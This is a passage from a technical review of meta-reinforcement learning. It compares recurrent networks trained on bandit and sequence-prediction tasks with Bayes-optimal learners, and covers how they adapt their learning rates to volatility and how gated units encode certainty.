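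Ortega and colleagues also describe an easier kind of training for when the trainer knows the best action in every task. The network learns to predict that action, which turns the problem back into prediction. The trained network then does Thompson sampling, which means it chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. This earns less than always choosing the arm more likely to be best. In the two-armed example with b = 0.8, the averages are 0.61 and 0.68 per trial.

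Training for reward is harder than training for prediction because the data shift as the policy changes and inaccurate beliefs are penalized less. An agent that puts b at 0.6 when it should be 0.7 still picks the same arm and loses no reward on that trial, whereas a predictor with the same error is penalized immediately. In theory, reward-trained agents have the same target as predictors, but their training signal guides them toward it less strongly, so experiments are needed to show how close they get.

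### Trained agents compared with ideal ones

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, in which an LSTM network forecast the next draw from, for example, a biased coin or a bell curve with an unknown average. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden parameters changed only between episodes.

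In all 14 tasks, the ideal agent needs only a short summary of the past. For a coin, this summary is the number of heads and tails. For a bandit with all-or-nothing rewards, it is the number of rewards and misses on each arm. Mikulik and colleagues used the Gittins index to choose bandit arms from such summaries. Over 20 pulls, the index is a very strong benchmark, though it is not proven optimal.

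After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of an ideal learner. For each task, ten training runs started out differently but converged on the same behavior. The bandit tasks took ten times as many training steps as the prediction tasks and used layers eight times as wide.

Two agents can behave alike and still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They treated each agent as a machine that uses an input and its current state to produce an output and a new state. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, both machines then give the same outputs, and the translation still holds after every further input. The researchers trained a small separate network to translate the states, fed both agents the same history, and measured the mismatch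 on 500 new episodes.

Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's worked very well. Translating the ideal agent's states into the network's was less accurate, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, the ideal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can turn one state into two. Ortega and colleagues had expected this, because nothing in the training objective favors a compact memory.

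In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well into the ideal agent's. A large random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts. A good translation is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to keep counts. The match in outputs is better evidence because it appeared only with training.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether memory was needed by using feedforward networks that saw only the last few steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. Widening the window to the whole episode nearly closed the gap in some tasks but not in others.

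### Predicting through hidden change points

None of these agents had to notice a change. Genewein and colleagues studied networks that did, but these networks only made predictions. They read sequences of 256 zeros and ones, divided into segments. The probability of a one was constant within a segment and jumped to a new random value at each change point. No signal marked the change points, and the networks' memory was not reset there.

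They compared the networks with algorithms that do the Bayesian calculation exactly:

- **KT**, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, handles a single segment. After s ones in n symbols, it predicts a one with probability (s + ½)/(n + 1). Like any equal-weight average, it cannot cope with change by itself. A version called the KT Oracle receives the change points and restarts its counts at each, which shows how well a predictor could do if it detected every change instantly.
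- **Partition tree weighting (PTW)** assumes that a sequence changes at its midpoint with probability ½, that each resulting half changes at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on. For 256 symbols this gives four change points on average. PTW runs KT on the segments of every division that can arise in this way and averages the predictions, weighted by how well each division fits.
- **LIN** averages over every possible set of change points. It assumes that a segment that has lasted k symbols ends there with probability 1/(2k), which is 1/2 after the first symbol and 1/200 after the hundredth. The longer a segment has lasted, the less likely it is to end at the next step.

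PTW and LIN are each optimal for data that follow their own assumptions. Genewein and colleagues generated training data in both ways and trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an extra memory store. They measured regret, defined as the excess log loss over a predictor that always knows the true probability.

On LIN data, all ten training runs of every design matched LIN almost exactly. On PTW data, the best run of each design came close to PTW, except for the plain recurrent network, which did slightly worse. Typical runs varied more. When the change points came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as the KT Oracle. Genewein and colleagues had no exact algorithm to compare with when segment lengths were drawn evenly from 1 to 256, but networks trained on such data beat LIN.

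Networks of the same design thus learned quite different assumptions about change, depending on their training data. One can edit h directly in a hand-built Bayesian learner, but in a trained network the corresponding assumption is spread over the weights, and, as Binz and colleagues note, changing it requires retraining. The close match also holds only for the kinds of change and the sequence length used in training.

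Genewein and colleagues' networks made no choices, so they never had to give up a likely reward to test whether another arm had improved.

### Choosing while the rewards change

Kuo and colleagues compared agents that do choose with the ideal policy. In their changing bandits, each of two arms switched at random between two states with different reward probabilities, independently of the other arm. They computed the ideal policy and trained standard RL² agents on three versions of the task, and in all three the agents earned close to the ideal reward. The simulation test showed the same asymmetry as before, and the agents' recurrent states were not a compact version of the ideal beliefs.

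RL² fell short on two harder tasks. In one, an agent had to find a treasure behind one of two doors while a tiger behind the other kept moving. The agent could give up a little reward to listen for a noisy clue. RL² earned less than the ideal reward when the clues were unreliable. The other task was an eleven-armed bandit with one informative arm, similar to the one that Wang and colleagues' network had solved. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gave.

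A second type of agent did nearly as well as the ideal policy on both tasks. Its recurrent part learned only to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a separate network chose the actions. The layers that produced its choices were the same size as those in the RL² agent, which suggests that RL² failed because training on reward alone did not find a good solution, not because its network was too small.

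In each version of Kuo and colleagues' changing bandit, the switching probabilities were the same in every episode, so a single assumption about the rate of change, fixed in the agent's weights, was enough. An agent that encounters both fast-changing and slow-changing episodes also has to work out which kind it is in.

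## Experiments in which trained agents adjust to the rate of change

An agent that does not know how often rewards change has to learn this from the same outcomes it uses to judge the arms. Suppose again that two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that these probabilities swap with a hazard rate of either 0.04 or 0.004, each equally likely at the start. An ideal learner updates the probability it assigns to each hazard rate as outcomes come in.

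Evidence about the rate of change builds up slowly. Twenty-five rewards in a row multiply the odds of the slow rate by only about 2.5. After a long run of rewards, one miss multiplies the odds of the fast rate by 1.14, and four misses in a row on the same arm multiply them by about 6. In an episode of 100 trials, even an ideal learner will often remain unsure of the rate.

### Fast and slow episodes without labels

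Wang and colleagues trained a network on a problem of this kind in the same 2016 paper as their fixed-probability bandits. The two arms gave rewards with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p jumped at random moments, often in some episodes and rarely in others. Only the rewards indicated which kind of episode it was. The paper describes episodes of 100 trials, but its list of settings gives 150. The network had 48 LSTM units, as before, and the discount factor was 0.8.

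The trained network, with its weights frozen, had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. UCB and Thompson sampling were weak baselines here because UCB was designed for fixed probabilities and this version of Thompson sampling was designed for gradual drift at a single speed, while the actual rewards changed abruptly.

The delta rule is a better baseline because Wang and colleagues gave it the fixed learning rate that worked best on average across these episodes. At that rate, 0.5, the last three outcomes from an arm make up 87.5% of the weight in its estimate. This short memory works well in fast-changing episodes but causes needless switches in slow ones. An agent can beat the rule by using a longer memory in slow episodes. It can also do so by reacting weakly to one miss and strongly to several in a row in every episode, so lower regret alone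 does not show that the network adjusted to the rate of change.

### Estimating a learning rate from choices

To check for such an adjustment, Wang and colleagues estimated the network's effective learning rate in each kind of episode. They grouped the test episodes into blocks of ten, all fast or all slow, and fitted a delta-rule model to the choices in each block. For any candidate learning rate a, the model works out an estimate Q for each arm from the outcomes that the network received. It then converts the estimates into choice probabilities:

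P(arm 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_1 − Q_2))).

The parameter β sets how reliably the model chooses the arm with the higher estimate. The fit finds the values of a and β that make the network's choices most probable. An agent that usually leaves an arm after two misses will get a higher fitted learning rate than one that usually stays through five.

A model with more adjustable numbers always fits at least as well, so Wang and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each one. In a block of 1,000 choices, a free learning rate has to make the choices about 32 times as probable to offset its penalty. Models with a free learning rate for each block scored better on the network's choices than models that fixed the rate at 0.5. The fitted rates were higher in the fast-changing episodes.

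Wang and colleagues tested whether the fitting method itself could produce this difference. Fast episodes contain more surprises and more switches, which could look like faster learning in the fit. They ran the same analysis on choices made by a delta-rule agent with a fixed learning rate of 0.5. A free learning rate did not improve the fit, and the analysis recovered the agent's fixed settings in both kinds of episode.

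The control shows that the method is unbiased for agents that follow a delta rule, but the network did not quite follow one. The model fitted the network's choices better with a lapse rate, which is the chance of choosing without regard to the estimates. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was not running an exact delta rule. For such an agent, the fitted learning rate summarizes behavior and need not correspond to any quantity inside the network.

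### Volatility that changes within an episode

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues later simulated a task in which the rate of change itself varied during an episode, as part of a theory of how the brain learns from rewards (*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, 2018). They modelled the task on a human experiment by Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, 2007), in which people played a two-armed bandit with stable and volatile periods. People learned faster in the volatile periods, as an ideal learner would.

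Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials each. The two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1. They swapped with probability 0.2 on each trial in volatile periods and never swapped in stable ones. Any trial could also start a switch between volatile and stable periods, with a small probability that varied between episodes. If the paper's formula uses the natural logarithm, these switches happened once every 33 to 90 trials on average, depending on the episode.

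After training, they froze the weights and ran 400 test episodes that followed the human experiment. Each had a stable half and a volatile half, in either order. Training and test differed in several ways:

| | Better arm pays with probability | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training, stable | 0.75 | none |
| Training, volatile | 1 | probability 0.2 per trial |
| Test, stable | 0.75 | none for 100 trials |
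| Test, volatile | 0.8 | every 25 trials |

The reward amounts also varied randomly from trial to trial, and the network received them as input before choosing. A good agent therefore sometimes picks the arm that is less likely to give a reward because its reward is larger.

Wang and colleagues tracked the learning rate over time by fitting a delta rule to windows of ten consecutive trials, pooling episodes whose halves came in the same order. They trained eight networks from different random weights, and the fitted rates were higher in the volatile blocks. In a control with a delta-rule agent whose learning rate was fixed, the fit again recovered the true rate.

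In training, volatile periods had no noise, so if an arm that had just given a reward failed to give one, the arms had certainly swapped. In stable periods, the better arm gave no reward on one trial in four, and this never meant a swap. A network could therefore have learned to tell noisy periods from noiseless ones instead of estimating how often rewards changed. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the fitted learning rate still rose in the volatile test blocks, which were also noisy. Wang and colleagues also trained networks without linking noise to volatility. They report similar results but no figures, and they note that adjusting the learning rate affected reward less in that version.

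#### Units that track volatility

Wang and colleagues found that 18 of the network's 48 units (about 37%) tracked volatility. They tested whether each unit's activity within an episode differed between the stable and volatile periods after controlling for the previous reward, the next action and the true reward probability, and corrected for the number of units tested.

Each of these episodes had one stable half and one volatile half, so the test could also pick out units whose activity merely drifted over the 200 trials. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which compared different episodes at the same trial, but the 37% comes from the first. They could also estimate volatility from the activity of all units together, and they checked this readout on episodes they had not used to build it. The activity therefore contained information about volatility, but showing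 that the network used it to set its learning rate would take an intervention, such as changing that activity and seeing whether the choices change.

#### Two learning rates

The network's behavior changed with volatility while its weights were frozen, which is evidence that its learning during the task was separate from the outer loop's weight training. The fitted learning rates were also thousands of times larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005, but this is weaker evidence because the fitted rates scale changes to an estimate, while the outer loop's rate scales changes to the weights.

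#### Newer human results

People do not always adjust their learning rates as they did in Behrens and colleagues' experiment. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) varied volatility and noise separately. People had higher learning rates when volatility was high, but the increase was clear only when noise was low. When volatility was low, they had higher learning rates with more noise, although an ideal learner would have lower ones. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025), adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment than in the stable one, the opposite of the optimal adjustment. The networks therefore match only one of several human patterns, and this match adds little to the evidence that they estimate volatility well.

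### What a higher fitted rate leaves open

A network could show higher fitted learning rates in volatile episodes without estimating volatility. The ideal learner with a fixed hazard rate of 0.04 is an example. After a long run of rewards, its effective learning rate is 0 for another reward and 0.12 for a first miss. When it is completely unsure which arm is better, the rate is 0.33 for either outcome. More frequent swaps keep it unsure more of the time, so a delta rule fitted to its choices would tend to have a higher learning rate in volatile episodes, even though the learner's assumed hazard rate never changes.

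Even simpler rules might behave similarly. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) examines models in which the learning rate depends on the size of the latest prediction error. If the learning rate rises with the size of the error, such a rule will update more after a jump in rewards, and jumps are more common in volatile periods. It does not need to track how often rewards have changed. The control with a fixed-rate delta rule does not rule out either of these alternatives, because both vary their learning rates from trial to trial.

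A better test would use two histories with different rates of change but the same recent outcomes. For instance, one could feed a frozen network either a calm or a volatile stretch, then ten consecutive rewards from one arm, and then misses. Ten rewards bring the learner with the fixed hazard rate to almost the same belief whatever happened earlier, so it would leave the arm after two misses in both cases. A learner that had estimated the rate from the earlier stretch would stay longer after the calm one. In the example with hazard rates of 0.04 and 0.004, the difference would be up to two misses.

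The volatility readout from the 2018 simulation is the closest evidence for this, since it suggests that the activity carried information about whether a period was volatile. But a network's uncertainty about the current arm also rises in volatile periods, and a readout trained to predict volatility could rely partly on that uncertainty.

Scores can also be misleading if swaps follow a schedule. In one task in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* (2024), the good and bad arms swap at the end of each 100-trial episode. One example network chose the better arm on 99.8% of trials. An agent that needs at least one bad pull to notice each swap could not exceed 99%, so this network must have anticipated most of the swaps. Networks made fewer bad pulls when they received a signal at the end of each episode than when they did not. Both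 of Wang and colleagues' training procedures used random change points, so their agents had no schedule to learn.

### Why linked arms make the task easier

In both experiments by Wang and colleagues, one arm's reward probability was always 1 minus the other's. As in the two-armed example with swaps, the agent therefore never had to return to a neglected arm just to check it.

When arms are independent, a change in an arm the agent isn't choosing does not affect the outcomes it sees. Suppose the current arm's average reward stays at 0.6, and another arm's was 0.3 when the agent last tried it. If the second arm's average jumps to 0.9, the agent misses out on an average of 0.3 per trial until it tries that arm again, even if it can detect every drop in the current arm.

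Checking has a cost, and the outer loop's discount factor determines how much of that cost an agent should accept. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a single pull reveals whether the second arm has improved and that any improvement lasts. If it has improved, the agent gains 0.3 now and on each later trial, worth 0.3/(1 − γ) in total. If it has not, the agent loses 0.3 once. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of an improvement is above

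(1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Probability of improvement needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

The 2018 simulation used a discount factor of 0.1, so an agent trained in it should check the other arm in almost the same cases as one trained to maximize only the next reward. The 2016 experiment used 0.8, which leaves more room for exploration, but the agent had no need to explore because the arms were linked.

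A network can learn to remember even with a low discount factor, because backpropagation through time can still adjust the weights that stored old outcomes. Both experiments therefore fairly test whether a network can use its past rewards flexibly, but they are a poor way to test whether it gathers new information when it should.

Another simulation in the 2018 paper did give the network a reason to return to a neglected arm. Each arm's reward probability rose while the network left it alone:

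p = 1 − (1 − p_0)^(n+1),

where p_0 is the arm's starting probability and n is the number of trials since the last pull. An arm with p_0 = 0.1 pays with probability 0.41 after four trials without a pull, slightly more than an arm with p_0 = 0.4 that the agent pulls every time. The trained network divided its choices between the arms roughly in proportion to the rewards they had yielded, as monkeys had done in similar tasks. This shows that a network can learn to go back to an arm when the delay itself improves the odds. Checking for an unpredictable change is different, because most checks find nothing.

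### Four arms that drift independently

Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, tested trained networks on a harder task of this type, with four arms whose average payoffs drifted independently in episodes of 300 trials. They tried 24 network designs and analysed the one with the lowest regret, an LSTM network with random noise in its internal computation. The noise was larger on trials when the network's activity changed more. They trained 30 copies of this network and compared them with 31 men who had played the same bandits.

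The networks and the men had about the same regret, but the networks changed arms much less often, on 14.5% of trials compared with 31.5% (both medians). To find out why, Tuzsus and colleagues fitted models of learning and choice. The best-fitting models used a Kalman filter, which is the ideal way to track drifting averages with bell-shaped noise. It works like a delta rule with the learning rate

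κ = σ²/(σ² + σ_o²),

where σ² is the learner's uncertainty about the arm's average and σ_o² is the variance of single payoffs around it. Uncertainty falls when the learner pulls an arm and grows while it does not. With the values that Tuzsus and colleagues list for their model, the learning rate settles at 0.38 for an arm pulled on every trial and approaches 0.88 for one left alone for a long time. An agent that behaves in this way adjusts its learning rate to its own uncertainty, even if the speed of drift is the same in every episode.

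In the choice part of the model, the probability of picking arm i is proportional to

exp(β(μ_i + φσ_i + ρH_i)).

Here μ_i is the estimated payoff of arm i, and H_i measures how often the agent has recently chosen it. A positive φ means the agent seeks out uncertain arms, and a positive ρ means it repeats its choices regardless of reward. The median φ was 1.32 for the men and −0.23 for the networks, so the networks slightly avoided uncertain arms. The networks were also more strongly inclined to repeat choices, with a median ρ of 16.6 compared with 9.7 for the men.

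When the networks did switch arms, it was mostly after low rewards. An agent that switches this way can respond when its current arm gets worse, but it is unlikely to notice when a neglected arm improves. The networks still earned as much as the men, who may have explored more than was useful. Agents can therefore have equal regret while handling change quite differently.

#### Larger networks

In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 30 networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 576 units. Only the 576-unit networks clearly favored uncertain arms, with an average φ of 0.80. They explored more selectively, switching arms on 12.9% of trials, compared with 15% for the 48-unit networks.

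The average regret over 300 trials was 1,394 points for the smallest networks and 1,209 for the largest, a difference of about 0.6 points per trial on arms whose payoffs drift around 50. The statistical evidence for any effect of network size on regret was inconclusive. Flimm and colleagues also retrained two of the largest networks because those two had performed extremely badly.

Kuo and colleagues had attributed RL²'s failures on other tasks to training on reward alone, not to network size. The results with larger networks do not contradict this. Small networks might be unable to represent a good exploration strategy, or training might find one more easily in a large network. Training small networks to imitate the large ones might distinguish these explanations, which comparing sizes with the same training method cannot do.

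#### Training at different speeds of drift

These experiments tested exploration but did not vary the speed of drift within the training set. The drift was faster in training than in the test. Flimm and colleagues defend this choice by citing an earlier preprint by Tuzsus, Pappas and Peters, *A meta reinforcement learning account of behavioral adaptation to volatility in recurrent neural networks* (2024). In that study, networks trained at medium or varying volatility adapted better to other levels in the test than networks trained only at low volatility.

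Training at medium volatility succeeded even though a network that always trains at one rate of change gains nothing by estimating that rate. It can learn a single assumption that makes it responsive enough to surprises, and this may carry over reasonably well to somewhat faster or slower drift. When volatility varies during training, estimating the rate can improve performance. To show that networks do estimate it, an experimenter would have to show that they respond differently to the same recent outcomes after calm and volatile histories.

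## How recurrent activity stores an estimate and its certainty

How far the next outcome should move an estimate depends on how certain the estimate is. For an arm with a fixed reward probability, the best estimate is 0.5 after one reward and one miss, and also after 50 of each. Another reward should raise the first estimate to 0.60 but the second to only 0.505. A network with frozen weights can update by these different amounts only if its activity carries some measure of certainty along with the estimate.

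### How a gate changes the size of an update

A gated recurrent unit computes four numbers at every step. With x_t as the new input, they are

r_t = σ(w_r·x_t + u_r·h_(t−1) + b_r)

z_t = σ(w_z·x_t + u_z·h_(t−1) + b_z)

c_t = tanh(w_c·x_t + r_t·u_c·h_(t−1) + b_c)

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_(t−1) + z_t·c_t.

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The update gate z sets how much of its old activity the unit replaces with the candidate c. (Some authors use z for the share that the unit keeps.) The reset gate r sets how much the old activity contributes to the candidate. In a network with several units, the first three lines use the old activity of every unit, each with its own weight. The links between different units are called lateral connections.

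Because the gate depends on activity, one unit can control how far another moves. Suppose one unit holds the estimate h, and the network forecasts a reward with probability (1 + h)/2. The unit's candidate is close to 1 after a reward and close to −1 after a miss. A second unit holds a number k between 0 and 1 that stands for uncertainty, and a lateral connection sets the first unit's gate to z = σ(4k − 3). The estimate is now h = 0.6, a forecast of 0.80, and the next outcome is a miss:

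| Uncertainty k | Gate z | New h | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.57 | 0.22 |

The weights, the old estimate and the outcome are the same in every row, but the update is about 15 times as large in the last row as in the first. In this arrangement, the gate equals the effective learning rate. Trained networks separate the estimate from its certainty less cleanly, and many units may help store both.

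A unit without gates follows the simpler rule h_t = tanh(w·x_t + u·h_(t−1) + b), which adds each new outcome to a sum. The outcome's effect on the unit's activity can vary only because tanh flattens out at the ends. Lowering the sum by 0.5 lowers the activity by 0.46 if the sum was 0, but by 0.06 if it was 2. The size of the update therefore depends on the estimate itself, so a single ungated unit cannot hold the same estimate with two different degrees of certainty, although a large group of such units can.

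Wang and colleagues used gated LSTM units but point out that meta-reinforcement learning needs only recurrence, not any particular gate. Ungated networks can learn two-armed bandits with linked arms, though gates may make the task much easier.

### Predicting a changing probability with 11 units

Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, measured how much gates help. Their networks received sequences of 380 zeros and ones and estimated the probability that the next symbol would be a one. The true probability jumped with a hazard rate of 1/75, about five times per sequence, and each new value could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the networks on 3,200 sequences, froze the weights, and tested the networks on 1,000 new sequences.

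The researchers scored each predictor on a scale from 0, for always answering 0.5, to 100, for an ideal learner that knows the hazard rate. Gated networks with 11 recurrent units scored 99 on average. The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time, training 20 networks of each design. They also tried two simple rules, a delta rule and leaky counting, and tuned both on the same training data as the networks. Leaky counting keeps running counts of ones and zeros that fade with age.

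| Predictor | Distance from ideal, compared with the full network |
|---|---|
| Full gated network | 1 |
| No lateral connections | 4 times |
| Leaky counting | 5 times |
| No gates | 6 times |
| Delta rule | 10 times |
| Recurrent weights left random | 12 times |

In the last design, training adjusted only the weights from the recurrent units to the output. This design performed badly, which shows that random recurrent activity, though rich in information about the past, is a poor substitute for activity shaped by training.

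The delta rule scores about 90, so one well-chosen learning rate is enough to achieve most of the gain possible for a predictor in this task. The mechanisms in the table matter for the remaining tenth.

Gating mainly reduces the number of units a network needs. Networks with three gated units scored within about 1% of the best score that larger gated networks reached. Ungated networks improved slowly with size and scored only 97.6 even with 1,000 units. Extrapolating from this trend, Foucault and Meyniel estimate that an ungated network would need more than 10,000 units to match one with 11 gated units. This estimate is rough because it lies far beyond the sizes they trained.

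To show where the advantage came from, each predictor's effective learning rate was averaged at each step over 10,000 sequences with change points at the same steps. In the full networks, the rate peaked after every change point, at the same time as the ideal learner's and almost as high. The delta rule's rate was constant by design, and leaky counting's hardly changed. Networks that lacked one of the mechanisms had lower, earlier peaks and a higher rate between them, so they reacted too much in stable periods and too little after a change point.

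A rule that simply learns faster from large errors would also produce peaks in learning rate after change points, so these peaks do not prove that a network tracks its certainty.

### Reading certainty from the activity

Foucault and Meyniel therefore tested whether the units' activity encoded certainty. They defined precision as −log s, where s is the standard deviation of the ideal learner's belief about the current probability, so a narrower belief has higher precision. They then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 units' activities to the ideal learner's precision on 900 sequences and tested it on 100 others.

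The precision reading had a median correlation of 0.82 with the ideal precision, although training penalized only inaccurate predictions and did not require a measure of certainty. When the precision reading was low, the network's next effective learning rate tended to be high (a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 in the ideal learner).

These correlations are suggestive, but reading beliefs from recurrent activity can mislead. Kuo and colleagues found, as Mikulik and colleagues had, that ideal beliefs can be read well even from untrained recurrent layers. A network could also appear to store certainty when it stores only the forecast, because a learner that forecasts 0.95 usually has a narrower belief than one that forecasts 0.5.

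Foucault and Meyniel used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to test whether the precision read from a network's activity merely reflected its prediction. The mutual information between the two was 5.2 in networks without gates, 0.7 in the full networks and 0.6 in the ideal learner, so the precision read from the ungated networks mostly reflected their prediction. In the full networks, activity could differ between two histories that led to the same prediction with different precision, and the next update was larger when precision was lower.

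### Changing certainty while holding the prediction fixed

The researchers then changed the precision reading directly. They could do this without changing the network's prediction because the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the units' activities, so changes to different units can cancel out. Suppose a network has three units, with weights of 1, 1 and 0 for the prediction and 1, 0 and 1 for the precision reading. Adding 0.1 to the first unit's activity and subtracting 0.1 from the second's leaves the prediction unchanged and raises the precision reading by 0.1.

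In the real networks, the added pattern q had to satisfy three conditions:

- w_p·q = 0, where w_p holds the prediction weights, so the prediction stays the same.
- w_s·q = δ, where w_s holds the precision weights, so the precision reading changes by a chosen amount δ.
- The overall size of q is the same for every δ. A random component that affects neither the prediction nor the precision reading makes up the difference.

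Foucault and Meyniel applied such patterns at 1,000 moments in 300 sequences, using five values of δ. Each time, they gave the network the next symbol and compared its effective learning rate with the rate in an undisturbed run. The learning rate rose when they lowered the precision reading and fell when they raised it, in proportion to δ. Networks without gates, lateral connections or recurrent training did not show this relationship.

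This is stronger evidence than decoding. In an ordinary run, the history of symbols drives both the activity and the learning rate, so the two can be correlated even if the network does not use the decoded quantity. In the intervention, the history, the prediction, the next symbol and therefore the prediction error were the same with and without the added pattern, so only the pattern could have changed the learning rate. Because the pattern's size was constant, differences in the strength of the disturbance cannot explain why the learning rate varied with δ.

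The intervention's artificial pattern may push the network into states it never reaches on its own, and the direction found by the regression may overlap with other signals, such as the time since the last surprise. The experiment shows that activity along this direction sets the size of the next update, as precision should, but not that the network calculates a standard deviation. The volatility reading from Wang and colleagues' 2018 agents would be worth testing in the same way.

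### Estimates of what the network is not observing

A bandit agent also has to remember what it has learned about the arm it is not playing. Foucault and Meyniel studied a similar demand in sequences governed by the probability that a one follows a one and the probability that a zero follows a zero. Each probability changed abruptly at its own change points, and only one mattered for any given prediction. Full networks scored 98 on the same scale as before.

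Weighted sums of the activity recovered both probabilities at all times, each with a correlation of 0.97 with the ideal estimate. For precision, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.76. Removing a mechanism reduced performance more in this task than in the simpler one. The score fell by 11 points without gates, 19 without lateral connections and 30 without recurrent training.

In another version, both probabilities jumped at the same moments, so evidence that one had changed was a reason to doubt the other. To test whether networks had learned this, the researchers gave them 74 symbols in which, for example, a one rarely followed a one, and then a long run of ones. Before and after the run, they measured the networks' estimate of the chance that a zero follows a zero. The run contained no direct evidence about that chance.

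Networks trained with joint jumps revised this answer more than networks trained with independent jumps, but none of the reduced designs showed a difference. The result is surprising because the training signal that favored this inference must have been weak, given that the two kinds of training led to almost the same prediction scores.

All of these networks make predictions rather than choices. Bandit agents may keep a poorer record of their certainty, because training on reward penalizes inaccurate beliefs less than training on prediction does. Kuo and colleagues found that, on bandit tasks with changing rewards, agents with a recurrent module trained to predict formed summaries closer to the ideal beliefs than agents trained on reward alone, though both earned nearly the ideal reward.

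### Activity that flips after a reversal

The third simulation in the 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues examined an agent trained on reward in a task with only two possible situations. They modelled it on an experiment in which monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. At any time, one side gave juice and the other gave nothing, and now and then the sides swapped without warning. Once a monkey had experienced the swap on one side, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had received any new outcome there. (Dopamine is a brain chemical whose release signals reward prediction errors.)

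Each simulated trial consisted of a fixation point, a left or right cue, a response and a reward. The rewarded side could change only after every fifth trial, with a probability of one half. The network trained for 100,000 episodes of five trials each. With its weights frozen, it changed its forecast for both cues after a single surprising outcome for one of them. This effect appeared in its prediction errors, as it did in the monkeys' dopamine.

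Wang and colleagues plotted the network's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. At the start of each trial, the activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which side was currently rewarded. When the rewarded side switched, the activity at the start of that trial still matched the old side, and by the start of the next trial it had moved to the other cluster. The network must therefore have carried its activity across episodes in this simulation, although the paper's general methods describe resetting the hidden state at the start of each episode.

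Within a trial, the activity also moved as the task went from fixation to reward, then returned to one of the two starting clusters for the next trial. The persistent activity in a recurrent agent may therefore be a repeating loop rather than a constant pattern. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found such stable loops in recurrent agents across a range of tasks and training methods. They argue that the loops protect memory from irrelevant variation and that their shapes reflect how different behaviors are related.

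The simulated agent did not need to track the rewarded side to act well, because it had to look at whichever target appeared and lost a point for a wrong response in either situation. It learned to remember the rewarded side because training penalized its critic for inaccurate reward forecasts. Although the agent was trained by reinforcement learning, prediction again shaped its memory.

### Adjusting a value or recognizing a situation

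An agent can handle reversals by value updating or by situation inference. In value updating, the agent keeps a running value for each option and adjusts it after each outcome, as a delta rule does. In situation inference, the agent has learned during training that only a few situations exist. It works out which one currently holds and derives the value of every option from that.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the forecast for one cue flipped after an outcome for the other. This rules out separate running values for the two cues, but not a single shared value, with one cue always worth the opposite of the other. Rewards in that task were certain, so one outcome showed which cue was rewarded, and a shared value with a learning rate close to 1 would have flipped just as abruptly. Any successful agent would also be expected to show two clusters when only two situations exist.

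Noisy rewards make the two mechanisms easier to tell apart. As before, two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and swap with a hazard rate of 0.04. After a long run of rewards, the ideal learner, which infers the situation, forecasts a 0.77 probability of reward. The table compares this learner with a delta rule that starts from the same forecast.

| | Situation inference | Delta rule, a = 0.2 |
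|---|---|---|
| Before any miss | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| After one miss | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| After two misses | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both estimates end up at 0.49. The delta rule's estimate changes more after the first miss than after the second, because the error is larger on the first. The inferring learner's estimate changes more after the second miss.

This comparison rules out a fixed learning rate but not a flexible one. A gated network that keeps a running value could keep its gate nearly closed for the first miss and open it for the second. A sharper test would use an arm that gives a reward every time. A running value would climb towards 1, whereas the forecast of a learner that recognizes only the two situations would stay at 0.77 however many rewards it received. The agent was not trained on such an arm, though, so the result should be checked with other tests.

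When only two situations are possible, a single number can represent both the estimate and its certainty. A belief of 0.95 that the left arm is good indicates which arm to prefer and how sure to be, and a belief of 0.5 expresses complete uncertainty. For networks like those of Foucault and Meyniel, the probability can jump to any value, so the network needs an estimate and a separate measure of certainty.

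### Reading the algorithm from behavior

Alver and Precup argue that the activity of recurrent meta-reinforcement learning agents is in general a belief about which task the agent faces. Besides the bandit with one rewarding arm, they tested a corridor with a goal at the left or right end. A normal agent searched for the goal on its first run and went straight to it on its second, averaging 15.5 steps. Between runs, they wiped another agent's memory and then told it where the goal was. This agent did equally well, as in the bandit.

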